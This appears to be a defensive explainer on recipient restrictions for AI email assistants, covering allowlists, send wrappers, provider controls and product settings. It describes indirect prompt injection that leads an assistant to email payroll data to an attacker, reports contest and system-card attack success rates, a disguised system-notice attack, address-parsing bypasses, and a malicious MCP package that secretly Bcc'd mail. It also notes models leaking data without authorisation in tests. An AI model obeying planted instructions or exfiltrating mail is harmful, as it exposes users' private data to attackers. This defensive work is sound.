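# Recipient restrictions on email and messages sent by AI assistants

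## What attack are recipient restrictions meant to stop?

An AI email assistant uses a large language model to read a person's mailbox, summarise threads, draft replies and, if its owner allows it, send messages. Recipient restrictions limit who it may send them to, for instance only colleagues or addresses on an approved list. Organisations need these restrictions because an attacker can write an email that gets the assistant to send out private data. The attack is possible because anyone who knows an email address can get text to the assistant that reads its mailbox, and language models do not reliably distinguish text they should only read from instructions they should follow.

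In what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. It is called indirect because the attacker is not the person typing to the assistant. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, list emails, documents and code repositories among the sources that expose assistants to the attack. It can lead to exfiltration, in which data reaches someone who is not entitled to it. Recipient restrictions address exfiltration by email.

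### How an assistant sends an email

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant as three components: a language model, a framework and an email service. The model takes in text and produces text, and has no connection to the mailbox. The framework is ordinary code, such as the widely used LangChain, that fetches messages, adds them to the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The email service, such as Gmail or Outlook, stores and delivers the mail.

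To take an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that the framework can execute. A tool call for sending an email has separate fields for the recipients, subject and body. Ordinary code can therefore read the recipient field without interpreting the message, and every recipient restriction relies on this.

The model's proposed tool call depends on everything in its input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the mail that the framework has fetched, and the list of available tools. An outsider can write only the mail, but that is enough to carry out an attack. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the victim's address and sends a message to it, without a stolen password or access to the victim's device, the mail server or the assistant's software. The assistant's permissions limit the damage, so an assistant that can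 search mail but not send it cannot email anything to anyone.

### From a planted email to a sent one

Suppose a firm uses addresses ending in northfield.example. Its finance manager has an assistant that can search her mailbox and send from it, and somewhere in that mailbox is the payroll summary, which lists what every employee earns. An attack could run like this:

1. The attacker emails the finance manager. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence, but one passage addresses the assistant and asks for the payroll summary to go to an address of the attacker's choosing.
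2. The next morning the manager asks her assistant to summarise the new mail. The framework fetches it, planted email included, and adds it to the model's input.
3. The model treats the passage as part of its task and proposes a tool call that searches for the payroll summary. The framework runs the search and returns the document.
4. The model proposes another tool call, this time to send an email, with the attacker's address in the recipient field and the salaries in the body.
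5. The framework hands the request to the email service, which delivers it.

The manager gets her summary. She may notice nothing until she looks in her sent mail.

A recipient restriction applies after the model proposes an email and before the email service delivers it. Code outside the model checks the recipients against the rule and allows or refuses the request. This check is not trivial, because a recipient field can contain a group or an alias. By the time the check runs, the attacker has already misled the model and the payroll figures are already in its input, and the rule does not change that. It blocks that delivery, but the model may then propose a different address, save a draft that the manager later sends herself, or write something false in the summary.

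A recipient restriction works even if nobody recognises the attack. If it blocks every address outside northfield.example, it blocks the attacker's outside address, however clever the planted email is. A system prompt instruction to ignore requests in emails does not guarantee this, because the model has to apply the instruction while reading an email written to override it.

The restrictions fall into four families, and products differ in which of them they offer:

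- An internal-only rule refuses any recipient whose address does not belong to the organisation.
- An allowlist names the permitted addresses or domains, and the software refuses everything else.
- A block on new or external recipients refuses mail, or holds it for approval, when the user has never corresponded with the address or when the address lies outside the organisation.
- A rate limit caps how many messages the assistant may send in an hour or a day, whoever the recipients are.

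How much any of these achieves at Northfield depends on the address that the planted email supplies. Five possibilities cover most of the difficulty.

| Destination of the payroll summary | Who can read it there |
|---|---|
| An outside address that Northfield has never dealt with | The attacker |
| An existing supplier | The supplier's staff, and an attacker who works there or has broken into the supplier's mailbox |
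| A colleague's compromised account at northfield.example | The colleague, and the attacker who has taken the account over |
| The support mailbox at northfield.example | Everyone on the support desk, plus anyone to whom the ticketing system shows or copies messages |
| A project group at northfield.example | Every member, including a contractor who works for another firm |

The colleague, the support mailbox and the project group all have Northfield addresses, so a rule that checks only the domain treats all three as internal recipients. But a message to any of them may have an outsider among its final readers, meaning everyone who can read it once groups, shared access and forwarding are taken into account.

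### How often the attack succeeds

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of this attack on an email assistant, a contest of the same name that ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and again from March to April 2025. The organisers, several of them from Microsoft, built a simulated assistant, and 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, each with the subject and body of one email. The simulated user only asked for summaries of recent mail or answers to questions about it. To win, a participant's email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the model call a tool that sent specified text to a specified address. At the hardest level, the text had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox, so that level was a small-scale version of the Northfield case.

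The system prompt had already told the model what to do about such emails. It was to send mail only when the user's own query clearly asked for it, and never on the strength of anything in a received message. On top of this the organisers tested five defences:

- spotlighting, which marks the retrieved emails so that the model can tell them from instructions;
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier that looks for injections;
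- a second language model acting as judge of the incoming mail;
- TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task;
- all of these combined.

In the first phase, which used Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, roughly 41,000 of some 371,000 submissions, about one in nine, got the model to call the send tool despite the system prompt's prohibition. The detectors flagged about 34,000 of these and missed some 7,200. Of those missed, 6,100 had the right address, and 3,000 had both the right address and the right text, so less than 1% of all submissions succeeded end to end.

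The percentage makes the defences look somewhat stronger than they were, since participants could try as often as they liked and many submissions were probes or near-copies. The share of teams that succeeded is a better measure of what a determined attacker can do. Against GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge model and 17% beat all the defences combined. Successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge, though the number varied enormously between teams. In the second phase the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. But the combined detectors also raised false alarms on 10% of 1,000 real business emails from the Enron archive.

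None of the five defences checked the recipient. The contest used one fixed destination, so an allowlist without that address would have refused all 6,100 undetected calls that named it. But participants knew which defences they faced, and with an allowlist in place they would have looked for a permitted address that they could read. LLMail-Inject has no data on how often they would have found one.

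The models in the contest are now old. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed its attacks, unchanged, on newer models that the participants had never targeted. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5. For the current version of the paper, they also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a catalogue of the contestants' techniques. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined these attacks after seeing the results, so a persistent attacker could probably succeed more often.

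*Your Mailbox Is Mine* is less reassuring. Its first version dates from 2025, but the current one tests models released since, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and colleagues argue that the usual injection fails because it openly competes with the user's request. Their attack instead plants an email that imitates a technical notice from the mail system. The email reports a storage or delivery fault and presents the harmful action as a repair needed before the assistant can finish its task. The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%) across six models and four frameworks, with rates ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Under the same conditions, standard template attacks had success rates between 4.58% and 8.13%.

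The trials covered four attack goals: sending private mail to the attacker, sending phishing messages to the victim's contacts, giving the user a false answer, and cluttering or deleting mail. Recipient restrictions are relevant only to the first two. Giving a false answer requires no outgoing message, and the attack achieved this goal most often, in 79% of trials.

Wu and colleagues then tested working software. They found 104 candidate applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, kept the 63 that ran properly with a test mailbox, and tried to extract a private message through each. They tested 870 combinations of application, model and mail service, and the attack eventually succeeded against all of them, after fewer than two attempts on average. Of the 63 applications, 57 act without asking the user to confirm each action. The results also include the six that do ask, so probably not every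 success was a message sent without approval. Applications from GitHub and Hugging Face are also probably weak evidence about the assistants that Microsoft or Google build into their own mail products.

The defence results matter more for recipient restrictions. The controls that did best were those that acted on the assistant's tool calls. Warnings in the prompt and markers around the emails barely helped, leaving the attack's success rate above 71%. Progent, a system that limits which tool calls the assistant may make for a given task, reduced the rate to 26.67%. A prototype by Wu and colleagues reduced it to zero in 480 trials. The prototype checks with the mail server whether the reported fault exists, then checks whether the user's task justifies the proposed action and its recipient. This result doesn't measure recipient checking alone, because the prototype used both checks together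 and was tested against the attack it was designed for.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many use tests from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests. The usual figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from Anthropic's July card, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in late 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its best and worst results. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

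| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's card, in Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic's card, in Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's card, in Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
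| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, in Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different values, so only large gaps between rows from different sources are meaningful. A firm that runs its assistant on Nemotron should expect the attack to work, while Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon resist nearly all of the attacks in the test.

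It is less clear how far these numbers apply to email. The scenarios in OpenAI's version of the test cover coding, tool use and computer use, and a single model's results can vary widely with the setting and safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time per attempt without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 in a browser across 129 scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The six models Wu and colleagues tested did not include Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so it remains unclear how well the newest models resist an attack tailored to mailboxes.

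Even at the best failure rates, some attacks succeed, and a recipient rule could still stop them. Anthropic's card gives Opus 5 a 0.2% failure rate on a single attempt. If that rate held for email, an attacker who sent one planted message to each of 1,000 mailboxes could expect two assistants to comply, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

Assistants also send mail to the wrong place when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, using the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The model still communicated with outsiders without authorisation in 1.4% of cases and leaked data in 4.5%, compared with 8.4% and 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A recipient restriction can also prevent these mistakes, but only if it blocks the wrong address.

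## How is a recipient checked before a message leaves?

A recipient check can be a dozen lines of code. Its value depends mostly on where it runs, because the recipients can change at several points between the model's output and delivery. An organisation can run the check in one or more of four places.

| Where the rule sits | Information available there | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The whole conversation, including the reason for the message | A planted email, or an ordinary mistake by the model |
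| The code that handles the tool call | The proposed recipients, the user's identity and the email that the assistant is answering | Another tool that can send, or code that adds a recipient later |
| The mail provider's sending interface | The final recipients of every message that uses a given credential | A different credential or sending route |
| The organisation's mail server | The recipients of all mail that passes through it, and often the membership of groups | Mail that leaves through an outside service |

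An instruction to the model is the weakest of these because nothing enforces it. Participants in the LLMail-Inject contest often got past such an instruction. It may prevent some honest mistakes, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a restriction.

Most developers can add a rule to the code that handles the tool call. Nylas, which sells a programming interface for email, recommends a "send wrapper", a single function that checks each message before passing it to the mail service and is the assistant's only way to send. OpenAI's action constraints, which the next section covers, also apply to the tool call. Code at this stage can use information that later stages lack, such as which email the assistant is answering. It can therefore take the recipients of a reply from that email and ignore the ones that the model proposes. Nylas advises this because it prevents a planted instruction from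 adding a new address, but it doesn't help if the attacker sent the email that the assistant is answering.

The wrapper checks only messages that pass through it. If the assistant can also run programs that can read the mailbox's access token, those programs can call the mail service directly and bypass the check, so only the wrapper should have the token.

A rule at the mail provider applies to every request that uses a given credential, so it still works when the framework contains a bug or malicious code. But the provider doesn't receive the user's instructions to the assistant, so it can't check whether a permitted address suits the task.

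An administrator can write a mail flow rule, which the organisation's mail server applies to every message passing through it. These messages include people's mail as well as the assistant's, so the rule needs some way to tell them apart. This is difficult if the assistant sends from the finance manager's mailbox, because a rule that restricted the assistant to internal addresses would also stop her from writing to customers. One solution is to give the assistant its own address. Another is to have the rule check for a label in the message, such as the headers that Microsoft adds to mail from some of its automation tools.

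### Can a sending permission limit recipients?

An assistant that works in Microsoft 365 usually sends messages through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's programming interface for mail, calendars and files, using the Mail.Send permission. An app that has this permission without a signed-in user can send as anyone in the organisation. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can limit the permission to chosen mailboxes.

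The scope set for an app's Mail.Send permission limits which mailboxes the app may send from and has no effect on where the mail goes. An administrator who enters a group of permitted recipients as the scope therefore lets the app send from those recipients' mailboxes. Rising Flight (2025), in *Management Scope*, asked on Microsoft's support forum how to let an app send to only four particular addresses. The accepted answer was that Microsoft's app controls can't do this, and that an app confined to one mailbox could still write to anyone. Michev (2026), a volunteer moderator on the forum, likewise says that administrators can restrict Mail.Send to specific users.

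Even the limit on mailboxes is easy to cancel by accident. Microsoft combines the permissions from Exchange and from Entra ID, its identity service. If an organisation-wide Mail.Send grant remains in Entra ID, the narrower grant in Exchange does not restrict the app. Permission changes can take 30 minutes to two hours to reach an app.

As a workaround, the answer to Rising Flight proposes giving the app a dedicated mailbox and adding a mail flow rule at the mail server that rejects any message from that mailbox to an unlisted recipient, whether in To, Cc or Bcc. The sample rule rejects every message from the mailbox unless a recipient matches a listed address. That exception might let through a message that has one listed and one unlisted recipient, so an administrator should test that case before relying on the rule.

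Gmail's send permission probably has no recipient setting either. Nylas's comparison of its own controls with providers' lists the providers' recipient limits only as an administrator's policy that is "hard to apply per agent". The comparison doesn't name Gmail, so a firm that relies on this should confirm it with Google.

Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES), which developers use to send automated mail, can restrict mail by recipient. AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES* describes a condition, ses:Recipients, that an administrator can attach to a program's permission to send. It covers the To, Cc and Bcc addresses. In the example policy, a program may send only if every recipient matches the pattern \*@example.com, so Northfield would use \*@northfield.example. If the assistant's software then tried to send the payroll summary to an outside address through SES, SES would reject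 the request, regardless of what had happened in the model or the framework.

According to AWS, the condition works only with two SES operations, SendEmail and SendRawEmail, so the assistant's credential should not allow any other way of sending. AWS also warns that the pattern match is case sensitive, so an address at Northfield.example, with a capital N, would not match northfield.example. An allowlist would then block a legitimate message, which someone will notice, but a list of forbidden domains would let a forbidden message out.

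Cloudflare, a network services company, offers something similar for programs that run on its servers. Such a program sends mail through a connection that its developer sets up in a configuration file. According to Cloudflare's *Configure send bindings*, the developer can restrict that connection to a single destination address or to a list of permitted addresses. If the program tries an address that isn't on the list, the service returns an error, which Cloudflare's *Workers API* names E_RECIPIENT_NOT_ALLOWED. A list of complete addresses is stricter than a list of domains but takes more work to maintain.

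The developer should always set one of these limits, because the default may be much looser than it looks. Cloudflare says an unrestricted connection can send to any address the account's owner has verified. But once the owner has registered a domain to send from, the account can send to any recipient. Cloudflare also accepts mail through a web interface and through SMTP, the standard protocol for submitting mail, from any program with a suitable access token. Its instructions for the recipient list cover only the connection in the configuration file, so an assistant with access to such a token might bypass the list.

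For mailboxes that it sets up for assistants, Nylas runs a check in addition to the developer's wrapper. Its outbound rules compare every recipient, including hidden ones, with a set of conditions. If a message breaks a rule, Nylas returns an error, saves no copy in the sent folder, and logs which rule matched. Nylas gives the example of a blocklist of domains that the assistant must not email. A blocklist can keep an assistant from emailing a competitor or a test system, but it offers little protection against exfiltration, since an attacker can use a domain that isn't on it. For an allowlist, Nylas refers developers to the wrapper. The outbound rules apply to a whole application, so all the assistants in it share them.

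### The check, step by step

Every email has two sets of addresses. The To and Cc fields are part of the message, and the reader sees them. The sending program also gives the mail server a list of envelope recipients, the addresses to which the server delivers. The two sets usually match, except that Bcc recipients appear only in the envelope. But the mail system doesn't require the two sets to match. For example, in an older sending interface that Cloudflare still supports, the program passes the envelope recipient separately from the finished message, which has its own To line.

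A sound check goes through these steps just before sending:

1. Collect every recipient from To, Cc, Bcc and the envelope.
2. Parse each entry with the same parser that the sending program uses. Refuse the message if the parser reports a fault.
3. Normalise the result: remove stray spaces, put the domain in lower case, and convert a domain with non-English characters to the form that the sending program will use.
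4. Compare the complete domain, or the complete address, with the allowlist.
5. Refuse the message unless every recipient is on the list. Refuse it too if the list is missing or any step fails.
6. Send to exactly the addresses that passed. If anything in the draft changes first, go back to step 1.

Let R be the set of recipients from step 1, A the set of permitted domains, and d(r) the domain that steps 2 and 3 give for recipient r. Steps 4 and 5 allow the message to leave only if R is not empty and d(r) ∈ A for every r in R.

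The requirement that R is not empty blocks a message when the check finds no recipients. This can happen if the mail library has a field for envelope recipients that the check doesn't read, and the model's tool call puts the only address there. Without the requirement, the message would pass the test that every recipient is permitted, because there is no recipient to fail it, and would be sent.

Suppose Northfield allows messages only to northfield.example addresses, and the planted email has led the model to propose sending the payroll summary to Priya Shah, a colleague in sales, with a hidden copy to someone else.

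| Field | Recipient in the tool call | Domain after parsing and normalising | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | Priya Shah, Priya@Northfield.example | northfield.example | Yes |
| Bcc | copies@billing-northfield.example | billing-northfield.example | No |

The check refuses the message because the second recipient's address is forbidden. A program that checked only the To field would have sent the message, and so would one that only tested whether each address ends in "northfield.example". The forbidden address passes that test, but its domain, billing-northfield.example, is a separate one that anyone could have registered.

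Nylas recommends running a new assistant in "dry-run" mode for at least 14 days. The wrapper records the intended recipients without sending anything, and a person then reviews the addresses. This can catch mistakes that an allowlist can't, such as a message to the wrong person at a permitted domain. But the sample code returns only the To list, so the reviewer wouldn't see anyone in Cc or Bcc. The dry-run output should include every address that the check covers.

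Step 6 matters because messages often wait between approval and sending. In that time, the user may edit the draft, or other software may add a recipient, such as a customer database that keeps copies of correspondence. The simplest remedy is to have one function run the check and then send the message immediately. If a message has to wait, the wrapper can store a fingerprint of the approved recipients and text, then check that the message still matches it just before sending.

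Nylas can do part of this. A program can attach a unique key to a send request, and if it reuses the key within an hour with a different message, Nylas returns an error. This feature is mainly meant to stop a retry from sending the same email twice. To detect a changed draft, the program has to create the key when it approves the message and keep it. The sample wrapper creates a new key each time it sends, so Nylas would treat the changed draft as a new message.

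### Refuse the message or remove the recipient?

When a message has both permitted and forbidden recipients, the software can refuse to send it or drop the forbidden addresses and send it to the others. Nylas advises developers to reject the whole request if any address fails the check.

AppSheet, Google's tool for building apps without programming, removes recipients instead. *How to send an external email via Bot*, Leandro Mantovam's post on a Google forum, quotes a warning that some recipients "violate your team's outgoing email allow-list setting and have been removed", which appeared after an automation tried to email an outside address. Nick Palatucci's *Sending email automation dont work* quotes another AppSheet message, which states that recipients at public domains or at domains other than the organisation's own "have been removed", but this time AppSheet marked the task as failed.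 The two messages don't make clear whether the remaining recipients always get the email.

Removing a blocked recipient and sending to the rest makes some sense for routine notices. If an app sends a delivery update to five colleagues and one obsolete address, the colleagues still need it. Cloudflare has an option to drop recipients on its suppression list and process the others. The option is off by default, and without it one suppressed recipient causes an error.

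If an assistant may be acting on a planted email, refusing to send the message is much safer than removing the forbidden recipient and sending the rest. In the Northfield example, removing the hidden recipient would still send everyone's salary details to Priya in sales. She is an internal recipient, but she isn't entitled to the payroll, and the finance manager never asked to send it to her. A forbidden address is some evidence that the whole message is wrong, including the text and the other recipients.

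Removing a blocked recipient also hides the problem, because the assistant may report that it sent the email and the user may assume that everyone received it. If the system instead refuses to send the email, somebody has to find out what happened.

An attacker who gets a forbidden address into a legitimate message can cause the wrapper to refuse to send it, but delaying an email is usually better than leaking it. If the wrapper only returns an error to the model, the model may try one address after another until it finds a permitted one. It's safer to stop the task and show the user the complete list of proposed recipients.

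### Addresses that lead somewhere else

Many faulty checks use loose matching. The ending test in the Northfield example accepts any domain that ends with the right letters. Checking whether the permitted domain appears anywhere in the address is worse, because an attacker can put it at the start of a longer domain or before the @ sign. Comparing the complete domain fixes both faults. It also rejects subdomains such as mail.northfield.example, so an administrator has to list any that the assistant needs. This is a useful precaution because a firm may have handed a subdomain to an outside supplier.

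Exact matching only works if the check identifies the right domain, which is harder than it looks. The standards for email addresses go back about fifty years and allow quotation marks, comments, several encodings and remnants of old routing systems, so two programs can find different domains in the same address. If the check finds a permitted domain and the mail software finds the attacker's, the message passes the check and goes to the attacker.

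Many websites send a confirmation message to a person's email address, then use the address's domain to decide which organisation the person belongs to. *Splitting the email atom*, published in 2024 by the web security company PortSwigger, showed that this check can fail at large services. PortSwigger's researcher found unusual addresses that a site read as belonging to one domain while its mail software delivered the confirmation to another. On GitHub, he obtained verified addresses at microsoft.com and mozilla.com, among others. He found related faults at GitLab and Zendesk, and all three companies had fixed the faults by May 2024.

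PortSwigger's conclusion that it is never safe to rely on email domains for access control is probably too strong for recipient restrictions. A website has to accept addresses from strangers, including odd ones, and may not control how its mail software handles them, whereas a firm can limit its assistant to plainly written addresses and choose the software that sends the messages. But the warning does apply to a check that takes whatever follows the last @ sign as the domain, as the sample code from Nylas does. PortSwigger showed that mail to an address ending in the permitted domain can still go elsewhere.

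Similar faults have continued to appear. GitLab's *CVE-2025-13033* (2025) records one from October 2025 in Nodemailer, a library that JavaScript programs use to send email. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-13033*, an attacker could write an address so that mail meant for an internal recipient went to an external one.

A later fault in the same library is good evidence for step 2 of the check. GitHub's *GHSA-cc9r-2j5m-2m83* reports that Nodemailer joined two pieces of text that the email standard keeps separate, which produced a domain that an attacker could register. Programs were at risk if they looked for the permitted domain at the start of the text or anywhere within it, or if they used a strict standard parser and ignored its warnings about malformed addresses. Programs that used Nodemailer's own parser for the check were safe, because that parser gave them the same wrong domain that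 Nodemailer was about to use, and they could refuse it. Using the same parser for the check and the delivery therefore matters more than using one that follows the standard. Version 9.1.0 of Nodemailer fixes the fault.

Domains with non-English characters caused another mismatch. Mail systems convert these domains to plain letters and digits, and GitHub's *GHSA-wmmp-3585-3rmp* reports that Nodemailer converted them differently from browsers and other standard software. A message could therefore pass the check because its address matched a permitted domain, then be delivered to a different domain. Asking the user to confirm the address might not have helped, because the program could have shown her the permitted domain while Nodemailer used the other one.

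A developer can't always use the sender's parser, because a remote service parses messages on its own computers. When the wrapper hands messages to such a service, it can reject all but simple addresses, meaning those with one @ sign, ordinary letters and digits, and a few common punctuation marks. It should then build a new address from the parts it has checked and pass that on instead of the model's original text. This rule would reject a few unusual but valid addresses, which an internal assistant at a firm like Northfield would hardly ever need.

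### When a tool adds a hidden recipient

A recipient check can also be correct but run too early, which was the problem with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service. It was an MCP server, a program that gives an assistant tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Developers downloaded it from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages.

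According to Koi, the security company that reported it, someone copied Postmark's genuine code and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly Bcc'd every email to the package's developer. Postmark confirmed it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software faults, also records that the package turned malicious in that version and leaked mail by Bcc.

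The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These are rough guesses from a company that sells protection against such packages. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025 and gives about 1,640 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm. That total includes the harmless versions, so far fewer than 300 organisations may have been affected.

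The assistant could propose a message to one permitted colleague, and a check on the tool call would correctly approve it. The package then added the second recipient as it carried out the request. This didn't require a planted email or misleading the model. The model had no way of noticing the change, because the tool only reported success. A mail flow rule on the firm's server wouldn't have stopped messages that the package sent straight to Postmark.

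To stop this, the check has to run after the last code that can change the recipients, as a limit at the provider does. If the package had been sending through Amazon SES under a policy that permitted only northfield.example, SES would have rejected every message with the extra recipient. The firm would have noticed quickly because its assistant could not have sent any mail.

If the provider has no such limit, the firm can keep the mail credential in its own wrapper and give third-party tools no direct access to the service. The tool passes its finished message to the wrapper, which checks every recipient, including any the tool added. Pinning each package to a fixed version and reviewing updates would also have helped, since the first 15 versions were harmless. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but this didn't remove installed copies, so firms that had already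 installed version 1.0.16 had to remove it themselves.

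## Which restrictions do current products offer?

A firm that buys an assistant has to work with the controls that come with it. As of October 2026, OpenAI and Gumloop, an automation company, let customers write rules about whom an assistant may email. Google's rules for Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office work, distinguish only between people inside and outside the organisation. Microsoft's guide to data policies in Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants, explains how to allow or block a whole mail connection but describes no setting for recipients.

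### OpenAI's workspace agents

A ChatGPT workspace agent is an assistant that someone builds for a repeated task and can share with colleagues. It can run on request, on a schedule, or in Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how the builder can restrict recipients with an "action constraint". The builder describes the limit in ordinary language, ChatGPT generates a rule, and the builder reviews it before saving. One of OpenAI's examples lets an email action send only to addresses at one domain, which at Northfield would be northfield.example.

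A new agent has no limit on recipients until its builder adds one. Its default approval setting, "Always ask", requires a person to approve each action that changes something in a connected app, such as sending an email. The builder can switch this to "Never ask" or choose separate settings for particular actions. Builders have reason to choose "Never ask" for an agent that runs overnight, when nobody may be around to approve its messages, and such an agent especially needs a limit on recipients.

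Action constraints limit what the agent can ask an app to do, but not what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for "confidential", but a search for something else can still return an email that contains the word. Likewise, Northfield couldn't reliably keep the payroll summary out of the model's input by banning searches for "payroll".

Each action constraint also applies to only one agent, so a builder who makes a second agent has to add it again. Colleagues with permission to edit an agent can configure its apps and publish new versions, so they can probably remove a constraint too. Someone who republishes a version that predates the constraint might remove it by accident.

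The builder also decides whether the agent uses the mailbox of whoever is running it or one connection shared by everybody. Agents in Slack have to use shared connections. If the builder connects a personal mailbox, other people in the Slack channel may be able to send mail from it through the agent. OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to no particular person. If that account has its own address, a mail flow rule can apply to the agent's mail alone.

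### OpenAI's constraints for a whole workspace

According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (April 2026), administrators can set "parameter constraints" on requests to apps across the entire workspace, whereas a builder's action constraints apply to a single agent. An administrator at Northfield could use a parameter constraint to restrict every agent, including those whose builders forgot to set a constraint.

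According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026), an administrator can limit the "to" field of an email tool to addresses at approved domains. The whitepaper's setup checklist marks parameter constraints like this one as optional, so a firm shouldn't assume that anyone has set them.

OpenAI's example covers only the "to" field. If the email tool also has Cc and Bcc fields, the administrator should constrain those too.

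The whitepaper also suggests limiting email searches to messages from approved senders. This could stop an attack much earlier, because a search would no longer return a planted email from a stranger. It wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over an approved sender's account. The administrator would also have to check whether the mail app can fetch messages in other ways, such as listing the newest ones, since a constraint on searches may not cover them.

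ChatGPT's model can take the constraints into account before it proposes an action. OpenAI presents this as a convenience, because ChatGPT can explain the limit to the user and suggest a request that complies. But a model misled by a planted email may also be able to use the constraints to pick an allowed address. This helps an attacker who can read mail at that address, for instance through a shared mailbox. Administrators may also get no warning, because the logs will contain no refused request if the model never tries a forbidden address.

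Parameter constraints apply to the tool call, so a malicious tool could still add a recipient afterwards, as postmark-mcp did. The risk arises when a firm connects its own MCP servers to ChatGPT, because these run outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI advises firms to connect only servers they know and trust, and to treat any data they send to one as shared with an outside party.

It isn't clear how an administrator currently sets a parameter constraint. OpenAI's current help page on the subject, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, has no instructions for it. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has removed the feature, because the instructions may be elsewhere. Still, a firm should find the setting in its own workspace and test it before relying on it.

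### Domain settings that don't limit recipients

The same help page describes a setting called "Manage domains", which controls which accounts people may connect to an app. An administrator could easily mistake it for an allowlist of recipients. If Northfield entered northfield.example for Gmail, employees could connect their Northfield mailboxes but not their personal ones, and the assistant could still email anyone from a Northfield mailbox. If the list is empty, people can connect accounts from any domain.

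The June whitepaper makes this mistake more likely because in one place it describes Manage domains as a way to "restrict external calls to approved domains". Elsewhere it recommends using domain settings to limit which accounts people link. The help page is more specific and gives setup steps, so it is probably the one to follow.

OpenAI has another domain control, which its support staff turn on when an Enterprise customer asks. It stops people from connecting company accounts to ChatGPT workspaces that the company hasn't authorised. This doesn't limit recipients either, but without it, the finance manager could connect her Northfield mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, where Northfield's recipient constraints wouldn't apply. The control covers apps including Gmail and Outlook, but it only blocks new connections. Existing ones keep working until someone disconnects them.

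### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

A person can also connect a mailbox to ChatGPT and ask it to send mail in a normal conversation. Action constraints don't apply there, because each one belongs to a workspace agent. Parameter constraints probably apply, since OpenAI describes them as covering the whole workspace.

The main control in these conversations is an approval setting with up to four options:

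- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads from an app or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT take actions that OpenAI considers low-risk. ChatGPT may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts, and is available only for some apps and accounts.

By default, OpenAI applies "Allow low-risk actions", so whether ChatGPT asks before sending an email depends on how risky OpenAI rates that email. This gives an administrator much less certainty than a list of permitted domains. According to the June whitepaper, ChatGPT requires confirmation for every external write action, but this doesn't fit well with the "Allow all actions" option. An administrator who wants a person to approve every email would need to choose one of the first two options.

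That choice doesn't affect workspace agents, which follow the settings their builders chose. An administrator could therefore require approval for every email sent from a conversation while an agent in the same workspace sends email without approval.

For apps that support it, the administrator can also turn off individual actions. Turning off sending is the strictest recipient restriction, and suits an assistant that only needs to summarise mail. A separate option to disable new actions affects only those the app gains later, so a send action that is already on stays on.

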